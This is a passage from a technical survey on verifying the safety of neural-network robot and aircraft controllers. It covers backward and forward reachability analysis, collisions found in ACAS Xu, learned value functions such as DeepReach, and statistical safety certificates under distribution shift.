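Another remedy is to repeat step 2 over the smaller set that step 3 produced. In the track example, the second round bounds the network over 0 to 1.5 m instead of 0 to 3 m. The network's output is exactly 0 over that range, so the answer again shrinks to p ≤ 1.

*DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) uses this loop but replaces the boxes with polytopes, shapes whose flat faces can point in any direction. It takes the directions of new faces from the faces of the target set. On the two-variable system, the error was 371 times smaller than with the original method, and the computation took about 0.3 seconds without any splitting.

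They also analysed a robot moving in a plane with one obstacle. After 15 rounds, the one-step backprojection set lay entirely inside the obstacle. This means no state outside the obstacle leads into it in one step, which proves without further computation that none does in any number of steps.

The computation DRIP needs can grow quickly, because the number of faces may rise exponentially with the number of time steps, and the number of corners with the number of state variables. A variant that never lists the corners is meant for larger systems and gives somewhat looser sets. Both of DRIP's test systems had two state variables.

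### States that may or must reach a set

With a disturbance, one starting state has several possible successors. Suppose the robot on the track can slip by up to 0.3 m either way in each step. From 1.2 m, it ends up between 0.9 and 1.5 m, so it may or may not enter the region p ≤ 1. From 0.6 m, it ends up between 0.3 and 0.9 m, so it must end up in that region. The states that may reach the region in one step extend to 1.3 m, while those that must reach it extend only to 0.7 m.

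Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, match each set to the property it can prove:

| Property to prove | Set to compute | Sound approximation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot never enters the failure set | States that may reach the failure set | Outer: it can include extra states but omits none |
| The robot arrives at its goal | States that must reach the goal | Inner: it can omit states but includes no wrong ones |

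The proof is invalid if it uses the wrong type of approximation. An inner approximation of the states that lead to failure omits some of them, which are then wrongly treated as safe. An outer approximation of the states that reach the goal can include states from which the robot never reaches it.

Inner sets are harder to obtain. Akinwande and colleagues use sampled states that reach the target to choose a candidate box inside the outer set, then use forward analysis to prove that every state in the box reaches the target. For a car model with four state variables, an earlier tool could not find an inner set of nonzero size. The new methods found one for every controller tested, although it was small.

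### Combining forward and backward analysis

Most verification tools work forwards from a set of initial states, computing a set that contains everywhere the robot could be after each step. This suits neural networks, which also run forwards, but it can fail when a policy can take either of two routes. Rober and colleagues describe a robot that passes above or below an obstacle depending on its exact starting point. A single convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle between them, so the forward analysis could not prove the robot safe. The backward sets stayed close to the obstacle and proved safety over nine steps. The backward computation took 2.4 seconds, and the forward one took 0.5 seconds.

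FABRIC uses forward analysis for at least the first three quarters of the time steps and backward analysis from the failure set for the rest. The system is safe if no forward set touches the failure set and the last forward set touches none of the backward sets. FABRIC proves that the system reaches a goal by showing that the last forward set lies inside the set of states that must reach the goal. Each analysis covers fewer steps, so error has less time to accumulate.

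FABRIC also handles nonlinear dynamics. It encloses each nonlinear function between piecewise-linear surfaces and encodes them, together with the network, as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, whole-number variables represent whether each ReLU neuron is on or off. The encoding of the network is exact, but such programs can take far longer to solve than ordinary linear programs.

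On an aircraft attitude model with six state variables, FABRIC's backward analysis produced refined outer sets more than 2,900 times smaller in volume than those from the earlier nonlinear method by Rober and colleagues, and it took less time. The older method often hit its time limit, which explains some of the gap.

The table gives run times in seconds for the largest controller in each benchmark.

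| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Steps | Forward only | FABRIC, avoiding failure | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart | 4 | 3 × 200 | 20 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Car | 4 | 1 × 1,000 | 50 | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 3 × 128 | 10 | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

One forward run settles both properties, whereas FABRIC needs a run for each. Counting both runs, FABRIC was 3.7 times faster on the car, but took about twice as long on the aircraft and almost eight times as long on the cart. The region covered is also tiny. The car's starting positions fill a square 0.05 wide in a workspace 24 wide, and its heading varies by 0.01 radians. The proof therefore covers ten seconds of driving from almost one spot and does not map S_π.

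*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) introduced CLIPPER, a forward verifier that bounds the dynamics and the network together on a graphics processor. On a standard version of the car problem, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, the forward method that FABRIC had been compared with took 3,941 seconds, and CORA, an established tool, took 13 seconds. Better forward analysis has therefore sped up verification of this kind of problem more than FABRIC's combination of forward and backward analysis did, though FABRIC could in principle use a faster forward method too.

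CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 benchmark problems, more than any other tool tested. No tool solved the problem involving a drone with 12 state variables. Difficulty depends on more than the number of variables, since *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) computed forward sets for six coupled drones with 72 state variables in total. In the position variables, these sets were on average 1.37 times as large as those found by dense sampling. The analysis covered two seconds of flight and small initial perturbations. There is no comparable backward result at this size, but backward analysis has been extended to other kinds of network. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes both forward and backward sets for controllers with memory.

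### Collisions found in ACAS Xu

An earlier backward analysis covered a complete set of operating conditions by slightly changing the controller. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it advises no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. For an early prototype, engineers compressed the original design's very large lookup table about 1,000-fold into 45 small neural networks.

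Many researchers had verified single outputs of the ACAS Xu networks, for example that they command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. That does not prove that the aircraft miss each other, because a later advisory can undo the turn. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore analyses the networks and the aircraft's motion together.

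A rounding step in front of the networks snaps relative positions, headings and speeds to a grid. The networks then have a finite number of possible inputs, so running them on each one gives their exact output without linear bounds. The algorithm starts from all near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and divides these into about 1.27 million pieces. For each piece, it computes where the aircraft were one second earlier, keeps only the grid cells in which the networks would have given the advisory in question, and repeats. If no earlier states remain, that piece is unreachable. If the path leads back to a separation of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km), where the system is not yet active, the algorithm has found an unsafe encounter.

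It usually found one in less than a minute. Replaying the encounters with the original, unrounded networks also produced collisions. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's straight path when the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the bearing to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

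Rober and colleagues found a similar flaw in their own ground-robot controller from the odd shape of its backprojection sets. They had represented headings as angles from 0 to 360°, so headings slightly left and slightly right of straight ahead were at opposite ends of the range. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output had to pass through 180° between those two extremes, which sent the robot backwards.

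Random testing would probably have missed the more surprising ACAS Xu collisions. Bak and Tran also ran 150 million simulations of encounters with changing relative altitude, and only about seven ended in a collision. The system's own aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of those seven or so, while the backward analysis found a collision at 964 feet per second.

Restricting that aircraft to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second made a proof possible. The proof required 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes on a large server. It applies to the networks with the rounding step, so it would cover a real aircraft only if the deployed system kept that step. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *ACAS Xu Benchmarks*, caution that rounding may not work for controllers with more inputs, and the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

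### What the proofs take as given

All these proofs assume that the dynamics are known exactly or within stated bounds. The linear methods, including DRIP, allow no disturbance. FABRIC accepts any bounded disturbance, but its car benchmark includes only a disturbance of at most 0.0001 in acceleration, and its aircraft benchmark includes none. The effect of rain on the braking car is a far larger model mismatch than these benchmarks cover.

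Bak and Tran chose assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. This makes the collisions they found more convincing, since the networks fail even under ideal conditions. It also weakens their proof of safety at high speed, which no longer holds if the intruder turns. They check for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot collision zone between checks. Known techniques can account for the time between checks by enlarging the sets.

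The controllers in these analyses receive the true state as a short list of numbers. A controller that uses camera images does not fit this scheme because it has thousands of inputs and no simple equation links the state to the image.

The analysis applies only to a fixed network, so engineers have to repeat it after each update. Each run takes half a minute for the six-variable drone model but about three hours for the goal property of the aircraft benchmark.

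## Learning the boundary with neural networks

Most drones and racing cars have too many state variables for a grid, so researchers use a neural network V_θ with adjustable weights θ instead. The network is hard to train because nobody has a table of correct values for a large system. Researchers either train it to satisfy the reachability equation or use reinforcement learning, which improves value estimates from experience, usually in simulation.

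### DeepReach

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, took the first approach. Their network takes a state x and a horizon T as inputs and outputs V_θ(x, T). Software can differentiate a network exactly, so it can put the output and its derivatives into the reachability equation at any point and compute the residual, the amount by which the equation fails to hold:

r(x, T) = min{h(x) − V_θ, H(x, ∇V_θ) − ∂V_θ/∂T}.

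The true V gives r = 0 wherever it has a gradient. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average size of r over 65,000 random points at each step, without needing correct values of V.

A low constant such as V = −100 also solves the equation and leaves no residual, so the training loss has a second term that penalises any difference between V_θ(x, 0) and the known margin h(x). Training begins with 10,000 steps on T = 0 alone. Over the next 100,000 steps, the range of horizons widens from zero to its full length. This time curriculum follows the order of a grid computation, in which the values for each horizon depend on those for shorter ones.

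The choice of activation function also matters, because the residual depends on the network's gradient. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its gradient jumps from one piece to the next. Bansal and Tomlin instead used sine functions, whose derivatives are smooth. On Air3D, the two-aircraft game, their network mislabelled 0.43% of the state space by volume. Networks with other common activation functions had a mean squared error about ten times larger than the sine network's.

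Training took 16 hours for Air3D and 17 hours for the same game in six dimensions, with similar accuracy. Doubling the number of variables barely lengthened training because the underlying value function was the same. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect the method to avoid exponential growth in general.

DeepReach was also used to solve a nine-dimensional game in which a pursuer chases two evaders. Analysing the vehicles in pairs misses some unsafe states, because an evader may be able to escape the pursuer only by turning into the other evader. DeepReach found such states, and in a simulation from one of them, the pursuer forced the two evaders to collide. No grid solution exists for checking the accuracy of the rest of the computed boundary.

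The two loss terms compete, and the result depends on their relative weight. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed the second term by writing the value as

V_θ(x, T) = h(x) + T · N_θ(x, T),

where N_θ is the network's output. At T = 0 the value equals h(x) whatever the weights are. They measured the share of the state space that a sampling test could certify as 99.99% safe. It rose from 41% to 61% for a wheeled robot among obstacles, and from 0.4% to 33% for a rocket landing.

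### Adding labels from simulated rollouts

DeepReach can converge to a badly wrong solution even when its training loss is low. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) show this in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* with a drone that moves only vertically between a floor and a ceiling. DeepReach greatly overestimated the drone's safe set, even with the terminal condition built in.

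DeepReach-MPC supplies approximate values as training labels, which it computes by model predictive control (MPC), a method that chooses commands by simulating their consequences over a limited time. From a random state, the program simulates 100 command sequences, keeps the one with the largest minimum margin, varies it and repeats the search ten times. The best minimum margin becomes the label. Apart from time-step errors, this label can't exceed the true value, because one of the simulated command sequences achieved it. A poor search therefore makes the label too cautious. Every later point on the best path provides another label without extra computation, so 300 starting states gave about 10,000 labels for the vertical drone.

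Training has three phases:

1. The network learns from the labels alone.
2. It goes through the time curriculum with both the labels and the residual in its loss. Each time the horizon grows by 0.2 s, the program makes new labels by searching over 0.2 s and using the learned value for the time beyond. These labels are less noisy than those from long searches, but they can inherit an overestimate from the network.
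3. Fine-tuning adds a much larger penalty wherever the network's value is positive and the label is negative.

The table gives the share of the state space that a sampling test could certify as 99.9% safe.

| System | State variables | Equation only | Labels only | DeepReach-MPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a thrust setting | 0% | 0% | 24.6% (true safe set: 26.2%) |
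| Racing car on a track | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |
| Publisher–subscriber test system | 40 | 38.2% | Not tested | 97.1% |

The labels-only network did worse than DeepReach-MPC despite having far more labels, about 10 million for the vertical drone. Of the three training phases, the time curriculum mattered most. Leaving it out reduced the certified share to zero for both the quadrotor and the racing car, while leaving out either of the other phases lowered it by at most about 11 percentage points. With the learned function as a safety filter, the simulated racing car had no collisions in 30 runs of 25 seconds, but it crashed in all 30 runs without the filter.

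DeepReach-MPC searches only over the robot's commands, so it cannot handle an adversary. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) extends it to two players by making two sets of labels. For the first set, the search optimises the robot's commands while the disturbance follows the worst direction according to the current V_θ. For the second, the roles are reversed.

One test of MADR used a six-dimensional pursuit game with a known grid solution and started from 100 states just inside the true safe set. The grid solution's pursuer caught the MADR evader in 17% of runs, the plain DeepReach evader in 71%, and the grid solution's own evader in 10%. On a simulated 13-dimensional quadrotor in adversarial wind, MADR stayed safe in 98.9% of runs, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS, a reinforcement-learning method.

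### Reinforcement learning and the discount

Reinforcement learning needs only samples in which the robot takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. It usually learns a function Q(s, a), which here is the smallest margin along the path if the robot takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Based on the recursion for V, the obvious training target for Q(s, a) is min{h(s), max over a of Q(s′, a)}.

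Low constants satisfy this target too, so an error in the initial Q may never disappear. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discounted safety Bellman target is

y = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ · min{h(s), max over a of Q(s′, a)}.

If two candidate Q functions differ by at most e, taking maxima and minima cannot increase that difference, and multiplying by γ reduces it, so after one update they differ by at most γe. Such an update is called a contraction. It has exactly one solution, and repeating the update from any starting point approaches it. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step, and notes that the solution approaches the true value as γ approaches 1.

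For any γ below 1, discounting moves the boundary toward unsafe states. It replaces part of the minimum with the present margin h(s), which is never smaller than that minimum, so the discounted value is at least as high as the true value at every state. Even with perfect learning, discounting can only enlarge the safe set, and every state it adds is false-safe.

For the car on the dry road, the true boundary at 20 m/s is 25 m from the wall. With updates every 0.1 s and γ = 0.99, the discounted boundary is at 22.9 m. A car that starts braking there hits the wall at about 6 m/s. With γ = 0.999, the boundary is at 24.8 m, but halving an error takes up to about 700 updates instead of 70.

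El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid this bias by putting the discount inside the minimum. For collision avoidance, the recursion becomes V(s) = min{h(s), γ · max over a of V(f(s, a))}. Multiplying future margins by a positive number doesn't change their sign, and they prove that the update is still a contraction. But over an infinite horizon, the discounted margins along any safe path shrink towards zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly zero and even a tiny learning error can change its label. A finite horizon avoids this problem.

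### The gradient-free method

When actions are continuous, a program can't find the maximum over a by trying every action. Many methods therefore train a second network to choose the action, and ISAACS also trains a policy for the disturbance. Each network's training target then depends on the other networks, which keep changing. DeepReach avoids this problem but needs accurate gradients of V, which are hard to learn where V has kinks.

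In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) combine parts of both approaches. They assume that each command and disturbance affects the motion linearly at any given state. In continuous time, the best choice for each is then always at one end of its range, as with the turn rates in Air3D. To find which end, the program simulates one step with each extreme and compares the learned values of the two resulting states. This needs only two evaluations per command or disturbance, and no gradient.

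The method divides the horizon into windows with separate networks and starts with the window closest to the final time. In each window:

1. A policy network learns to imitate the extreme actions found by the comparisons.
2. The value network learns from two kinds of target in equal parts: one-step targets that use the extreme actions, and longer simulations that use the policy network.
3. Fine-tuning compares the values with simulations that run to the end of the window, and gives extra weight to false-safe states.
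4. The program freezes the networks, and their values become the starting point for the preceding window.

The method needs no discount because each window builds on values that no longer change. The table compares it with DeepReach-MPC and with reinforcement learning (ISAACS, or a related method for the narrow passage).

| System | State variables | Measure | Gradient-free | DeepReach-MPC | Reinforcement learning |
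| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two cars in a narrow passage | 10 | Successful runs | 99.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Quadrotor at a gate | 13 | Successful runs | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Quadrotor at a gate | 13 | Failing states labelled safe | 0.14% | 1.95% | 67.7% |
| Publisher–subscriber | 40 | Mean squared error | 0.006 | 0.007 | 1.717 |
| Publisher–subscriber | 80 | Mean squared error | 0.023 | 0.026 | 5.886 |

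In the narrow passage, one car must give way early in an eight-second manoeuvre. All the starting states tested were safe by construction, but DeepReach-MPC labelled them all unsafe. The reinforcement-learning baseline labelled nearly all of them safe, yet its controller rarely succeeded. Two of the new method's developers also created DeepReach-MPC, so it is unlikely that DeepReach-MPC failed because it was run badly. The eight-second horizon is much longer than the 1.0 to 1.2 seconds used in DeepReach-MPC's original tests.

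The quadrotor's success rate is low mainly because failure is unavoidable from most random starting states, as gravity soon pulls the drone past its vertical speed limit. The learned boundary was also conservative, labelling as unsafe about 20% of the states from which the drone succeeded.

The 80-dimensional result is weaker evidence about robots than it seems, because the publisher–subscriber system is a mathematical test problem about reaching a target and splits into simple parts. This structure is also why its exact solution is known. DeepReach-MPC was almost as accurate on this problem.

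The method also works when nobody can write down how the input changes. Feng and colleagues trained it on a 128 × 128 overhead image of a racetrack and the car's speed and steering. In 50 simulated 40-second trials, the filtered car never crashed on familiar or new tracks. Without the filter, it crashed in about half the trials. After further training on smaller tracks, a physical model car completed ten laps without a collision at up to 1.5 m/s. An external motion-capture system supplied its position.

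The method considers only extreme actions, but with finite time steps the best command may lie in between, so it does not converge to the exact solution. For a robot without an adversary, this error is always on the cautious side. In the narrow passage, the success rate stayed above 93% for time steps from 0.05 to 0.15 s but fell to 79% at 0.3 s. It also fell to 82% at 0.025 s, probably because errors accumulate over more steps.

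### How small errors become false-safe states

A learned boundary can be useless even when its average error is low. In the six-dimensional pursuit game, Teoh and colleagues report that the ISAACS solution scored 0.93 for overlap with the true solution, where 1 is perfect. But ISAACS labelled only 0.37% of the region unsafe, while the true figure is 7.51%, so it missed at least 95% of the unsafe states. The score is high because it matches the overlap of the safe sets, which fill more than 92% of the region in both solutions. Plain DeepReach scored 0.97 and missed at least 39% of the unsafe states.

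An error in the value changes a state's label only if it flips the value's sign, so errors near the boundary matter most. A safety filter makes this worse, because the task policy can repeatedly bring the robot back to that boundary.

The usual loss also treats dangerous and cautious errors alike. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s. One network places the boundary 20 m from the wall, using V = p − v²/20, and another places it 30 m away, using V = p − 3v²/40. Their residuals are −4 and +4 m/s. DeepReach's loss uses only the size of the residual, so it penalises them equally. But with the first boundary the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s, while with the second it brakes 5 m early. ConDR, the conservative method of Givens and colleagues, uses a loss that favours cautious errors. The fine-tuning in DeepReach-MPC and the gradient-free method has a similar aim, but it can correct only the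 errors that sampled labels reveal.

Random samples can miss important states. During the 100,000 curriculum steps for the 13-dimensional quadrotor, DeepReach-MPC computes the residual at about 6.5 billion sampled points, while a grid with only six points per axis would have about 13 billion. The network interpolates between samples, but a narrow group of unsafe states, such as fast approaches at an unusual tilt, may contribute almost nothing to the average loss.

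Weighting the loss towards the boundary is a partial remedy. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025), in *ORN-CBF*, trained a network on grid solutions with a loss that gives more weight to states whose value is near zero. They also wrote the value as the distance to the nearest observed obstacle minus a non-negative quantity, so no state inside an observed obstacle can count as safe. This rules out the most obvious false-safe states, but not those in which the robot is clear of the obstacle and moving too fast to stop.

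A robot may also crash from a state where the best controller could have kept it safe, because the learned controller is poor. Its fallback action depends on the gradient of V_θ or on a separate policy network, and either can be inaccurate. Lin and Bansal (2023) therefore test a learned safe set by simulating the learned controller from sampled states in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*.

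### What convergence proofs require

*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) proves that DeepReach can in principle find the right boundary. If the largest errors in the equation and the terminal condition go to zero, the largest difference between V_θ and V over any bounded region also goes to zero. The paper also proves that networks exist for which both errors are arbitrarily small.

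If the largest error had a known bound, a safety margin of that size would remove every false-safe state. But the theorem describes a limit and does not bound the error after a given amount of training.

Trained networks don't meet the proof's conditions either. The proof assumes that V is smooth, but V often has kinks, and even the Air3D boundary has points without a gradient. The usual loss is an average, so it can be small even when the largest residual is large. Hofgard's version penalises the largest residual instead, but a program can search for it only at sampled points. Givens and colleagues also note that a trained network's residual is typically nonzero at most points.

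Penalising the largest residual still helped in practice. A DeepReach network trained for 16 hours on the average loss was least accurate when the two aircraft flew head-on. About five minutes of further training on the largest sampled residual brought its boundary noticeably closer to the true one.

The contraction proof for reinforcement learning assumes exact updates at every state. A neural network learns from samples, and changing its weights to correct the value of one state also changes the values of others. The proof therefore does not guarantee that a trained Q network reaches the discounted solution. Even that solution classifies some unsafe states as safe.

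## Statistical certificates and what survives a change of distribution

No training method guarantees an accurate boundary, so engineers test a learned safe set after training. They simulate the learned policy from states that the network labels safe and count the failures. They then use statistical theory to turn this count into a certificate for new states from the same distribution. If the distribution of states changes, the certificate weakens by an amount that depends on the size of the shift, so engineers need a bound on that size to know how much of the certificate still holds.

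### Counting failures in simulated runs

Lin and Bansal test a value function V_θ and its policy π in four steps:

1. Choose a level ℓ and let S be the set of states with V_θ(x) ≥ ℓ.
2. Draw N states independently at random from S.
3. Simulate π from each state and count the runs, k, that enter the failure set F. (Researchers call such a simulated run a rollout.)
4. Find the smallest ε for which

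Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, with i running from 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With confidence 1 − β, the policy then fails from at most a fraction ε of S. The sum is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure probability is ε. A set with a higher failure probability would produce so few failures even more rarely.

If no rollout fails, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N. Supporting "failure probability at most 1%" with 99.9% confidence then requires 0.99^N ≤ 0.001, so N must be at least 688. The same claim requires 920 rollouts if one fails and about 2,400 if ten fail.

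When a set has too many failures, raising ℓ removes the states closest to the learned boundary, and the test can start again. Each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so the error probabilities β add up. Lin and Bansal use β = 10⁻¹⁶, so testing a thousand levels fixed in advance has a total error probability of at most 10⁻¹³. Each test at this β needs only about five times as many rollouts as a test at 99.9% confidence.

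The main example has three cars that drive at constant speed and can only steer, with nine state variables in total. An earlier version of the method could certify only sets in which no sampled state failed, and the largest set it certified as 99.999% safe filled 56% of the state space. Tolerating some failures lowered the certified safety to 99.974% but raised the share to 81%. The earlier version had excluded a quarter of the state space because of a few badly wrong values.

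The rollouts can also improve the value function. Lin and Bansal retrained V_θ to predict the smallest margin in each rollout, weighting dangerous errors a thousand times as heavily as cautious ones. The table shows the share of the state space that they could certify as 99.99% safe before and after retraining.

| Problem | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
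| Three cars | 9 | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0% | 19% |

The rollouts use the learned policy, so they certify part of S_π. They include no adversary, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

### Scenario optimization and conformal prediction

Two fields of statistics lead to the same bound. Scenario optimization replaces a requirement that must hold in every possible case with one that must hold in N random cases, then bounds the probability that a new case violates the requirement. One version lets the user discard k of the sampled cases but weakens the bound. In the rollout test, the cases are starting states, and the discarded ones are those whose rollouts failed.

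Conformal prediction gives each sample a score, where a higher score is worse. Here the score is the smallest margin in the rollout with its sign reversed. The method finds a threshold that a new score exceeds with probability at most α. It sorts n calibration scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 scores and α = 10%, this is the 90th. A new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined list, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 10%. Failure detectors often set their alarm thresholds this way.

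The argument assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 samples is equally likely. Independent samples from one distribution are exchangeable, but adding a sample from a different distribution generally violates this assumption.

The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a guarantee for the calibration set actually drawn, which can hold only with some stated confidence. A robot's operator usually has one calibration set and therefore needs the guarantee for that set, which the rollout bound provides.

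Lin and Bansal derive the bound by both methods and prove that split conformal prediction, the version described here, always reduces to a scenario problem. In the conformal version, the safe fraction of S follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, whose mean is (N − k)/(N + 1). After 688 failure-free rollouts, the mean is 99.85%, and the probability of a value below 99% is 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or about one in a thousand, as before. The true fraction is fixed, and the distribution describes the uncertainty that comes from estimating it with a random sample.

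### A fraction of states, not the risk at each state

The certificate bounds the probability of failure for a state drawn from S under the sampling distribution, but not for any particular state. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed policy, a given state leads to failure either every time or never, so a certificate of "at most 1%" can hold even if some states always fail.

Suppose a network places the boundary for the car on the dry road at p = v²/18 instead of p = v²/16, and the tests sample uniformly from distances up to 200 m and speeds up to 20 m/s. Of the states labelled safe, 0.5% are false-safe, so the bound of "at most 1%" is correct. But if a task policy always drives at the wall at 20 m/s, a safety filter that uses the network's boundary brakes too late and the car hits the wall on every run.

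The car now visits different states than it did in the test, although the car and the road have not changed. A certificate for a filtered robot should therefore come from runs of the complete system, including the task policy and the filter.

### Certifying a complete filter

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) tested the complete system on a simulated highway, where a car overtakes a slower one while another vehicle approaches from the opposite direction. The scenario has ten state variables. They trained five value functions by reinforcement learning, each with its own fallback policy and different random initial weights.

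Tabbara and colleagues use conformal prediction to correct each value function V_θ for overestimation. From 10,000 calibration states, they measure how far V_θ exceeds the value that the fallback policy actually achieves, then subtract a high quantile of this overestimate from V_θ. The filter intervenes if the corrected value of the next state is zero or less. The ensemble intervenes only when all five corrected values are zero or less, and then follows the fallback policy with the highest corrected value.

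In 50 trials, the task policy alone crashed or left the road 46% of the time. The single filters failed in 2% to 22% of trials and the ensemble in 4%. Tabbara and colleagues describe the ensemble as matching its best member, although the ensemble failed twice and the best member once. Fifty trials are too few to tell whether their failure rates differ. With two failures in 50, the rollout bound only puts the ensemble's failure rate at or below about 12%, with 95% confidence.

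Failure rates did not fall steadily as the margins grew, although a larger margin should make a filter safer. The filter whose value function had the largest correction failed most often, at 22%. Besides the small number of trials, Tabbara and colleagues suspect a distribution shift. A large margin from calibration activates the fallback policy far from other vehicles, but that policy had trained mostly in states close to danger.

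Their second stage avoids this problem. They hold the filter fixed, run it from N new starting states, count k failures and apply Beta(N − k, k + 1). The certificate then covers the deployed system, provided that the starting states come from the deployment distribution.

### How far a shift can raise the failure rate

Suppose the failure probability is at most 1% under the calibration distribution P, and the robot then operates under a different distribution Q. The bound on the failure probability under Q depends on how one measures the difference between P and Q.

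The total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Failure is an event, so its probability can rise by at most this distance. A distance of 0.05 can raise a 1% failure probability to at most 6%. It reaches 6% if the shift moves 5% of all runs from safe states to failing ones.

The likelihood ratio compares how often each state occurs under Q and under P. If no state is more than five times as likely under Q as under P, the failing states together are also at most five times as likely, so a 1% failure probability under P becomes at most 5% under Q.

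Further testing helps only with the second result, although the two look similar. Each row of the table gives the 99.9% confidence bounds, assuming no rollout failed.

| Rollouts | Failure rate without a shift | Total-variation shift of 0.05 | Likelihood ratio of at most 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 688 | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| 3,451 | 0.2% | 5.2% | 1% |
| 6,905 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

If the likelihood ratio is limited, five times as many rollouts restore the original 1% bound, but with a total-variation shift of 0.05, no number of rollouts can bring the bound below 5%. Large likelihood ratios can also arise easily. In the example of the car with the misplaced boundary, the false-safe states made up 0.5% of the tests but appeared in every run, so they became about 200 times as likely.

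Both calculations assume that each state leads to the same outcome before and after the shift. Rain breaks this assumption because the car now fails from states where it used to stop. One then has to compare distributions of whole trajectories, but every full stop on the wet road differs from every full stop on the dry one, so the total-variation distance is 1 and the bound is useless. A worst-case margin for weaker braking is more suitable.

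### Robust conformal prediction

Robust conformal prediction raises the threshold in advance, so that it remains valid for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. One family of distances is the f-divergences. They take the likelihood ratio q/p of the two distributions, apply a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and average the result over P:

D_f(Q, P) = average under P of f(q/p).

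Let g(b) be the smallest probability that any Q within distance ρ of P can give to an event whose probability under P is b. For total variation, f(z) = |z − 1|/2 and g(b) = max(0, b − ρ). A threshold that should hold with probability 1 − α after the shift must therefore hold with probability 1 − α + ρ before it, plus a small correction for the finite sample. If ρ is at least α, this level reaches 100% and no finite threshold is enough.

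For example, with 500 calibration scores, α = 20% and ρ = 0.172, ordinary conformal prediction uses the 401st smallest score, while the robust version uses the 487th, which is close to the worst score in the sample.

Wasserstein distances measure how far scores move instead of how their probabilities change. In the strictest version, no score moves by more than w, so adding w to the threshold is enough. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance combines both ideas by letting every score move by up to w and a fraction ρ of them move anywhere. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold for K calibration scores as w plus their quantile at level 1 − b + ρ, where b = α + (α − ρ − 2)/K.

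Suppose a car has made 1,000 test stops from 20 m/s, and the engineer wants a braking distance that 95% of future stops will not exceed. Without a distribution shift, that distance is the 951st shortest stop. If worn tyres can add up to 2 m to each stop, and up to 3% of stops are on ice and can take any distance, the distance becomes the 982nd shortest stop plus 2 m.

Long and colleagues explain that choosing a higher quantile barely changes the threshold where scores are dense, but can overshoot where they are sparse, as they often are among the worst cases. Adding a distance to the threshold can avoid the overshoot, they note, but justifying the size of that distance requires knowledge of the unknown distribution.

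### A test on drone swarms

In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the total-variation method on simulated swarms of five to ten drones flying among 14 obstacles. A neural network used the first 50 time steps to predict the flight up to step 120. The task was to judge whether one drone would avoid the ground and the obstacles and reach its goal. To create the distribution shift, they reduced the swarm's reference speed from 6 to 5.9.

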